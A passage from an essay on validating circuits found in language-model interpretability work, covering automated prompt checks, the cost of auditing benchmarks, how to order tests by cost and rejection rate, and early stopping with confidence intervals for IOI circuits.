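Writing prompts and running experiments should take less effort as agents improve. Seth and colleagues' software can already generate and check corrupted prompts, although it may find nothing suitable to change in safety-related prompts. It discarded 69 of 334 pairs in one dataset about refusing harmful requests because the two prompts did not line up token by token.

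Agents can also check the tests for faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this costs an average of about $0.60 per benchmark task, or $200–$400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. A similar check of a few hundred circuit prompts would cost little compared with a round of unlearning.

Ground truth is harder to get. People spent a lot of time working out the published circuits. An agent could produce many more descriptions, but someone would still have to check which are right. Ground truth is easy to get from models with known circuits, but only for simple mechanisms.

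Keeping tests unseen may even take more work, because a faster agent submits more candidates and each may need a fresh test. Independent judgement may not get cheaper. Calling another model as a judge costs little, but a model trained on the same papers as the agent is not an independent expert.

### An order of testing

Suppose 100 circuits must pass two tests, each of which rejects half the circuits it is run on. One test takes 1 unit of work per circuit and the other takes 100. Running the 1-unit test first takes 100 × 1 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 units in total. Running the 100-unit test first takes 100 × 100 + 50 × 1 = 10,050.

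More generally, if a test costs c and rejects a share r of the circuits that reach it, the cheapest order runs the tests from the lowest c/r to the highest. This assumes that each test's rejection rate doesn't depend on which tests came before it. There are no good estimates of r for circuit tests, so the following order relies on their costs and on some judgement about which faults are common:

1. Check the prompts before discovery. Seth and colleagues' software runs eight basic checks, including whether the model usually answers correctly.
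2. Find the circuit several times with a fast method, and compare its faithfulness with that of random circuits of the same size.
3. Measure agreement on correct answers and errors separately, starting with a small sample of errors.
4. Test transfer on two or three prompt families before preparing more.
5. Write down a few failures that the mechanism predicts and check them. Then copy activations at the claimed location and at random ones.
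6. Move on to large-scale failure prediction, unlearning or audits if the circuit's intended use calls for them.

A circuit that fails to transfer, like some that Rai and colleagues found, may still be right for its own prompt family, so the researcher should narrow the claim and continue rather than discard the circuit. A test that takes little compute can also be the wrong filter for a particular use. In Seth and colleagues' pruning experiment, for example, filtering by faithfulness under patching could have removed the most useful candidates.

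Stopping early after a clear failure can save many prompts. Suppose a circuit for IOI has to match at least half of the model's errors, about what random guessing between the names would achieve. The researcher plans to check the results twice, after 50 errors and after 385, and uses a 97.5% confidence interval each time to keep the overall error rate within 5%. If the circuit matches 8 of the first 50, the interval runs from about 8% to 31%, entirely below half, so she can stop after about 5,650 prompts instead of 43,550. Checking early slightly widens the margin at the end, from 5 points to 5.7.

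Stopping after a successful test is reasonable when the tests already cover the claim or the intended use. Someone who claims only that certain heads carry the position of a repeated name in IOI prompts doesn't need an unlearning experiment. An engineer who only wants a smaller model can skip the tests of mechanism and compare the pruned model with one pruned by a standard method. But a researcher who stops as soon as the results look good needs an interval that allows for repeated checking, such as Asiaee's.
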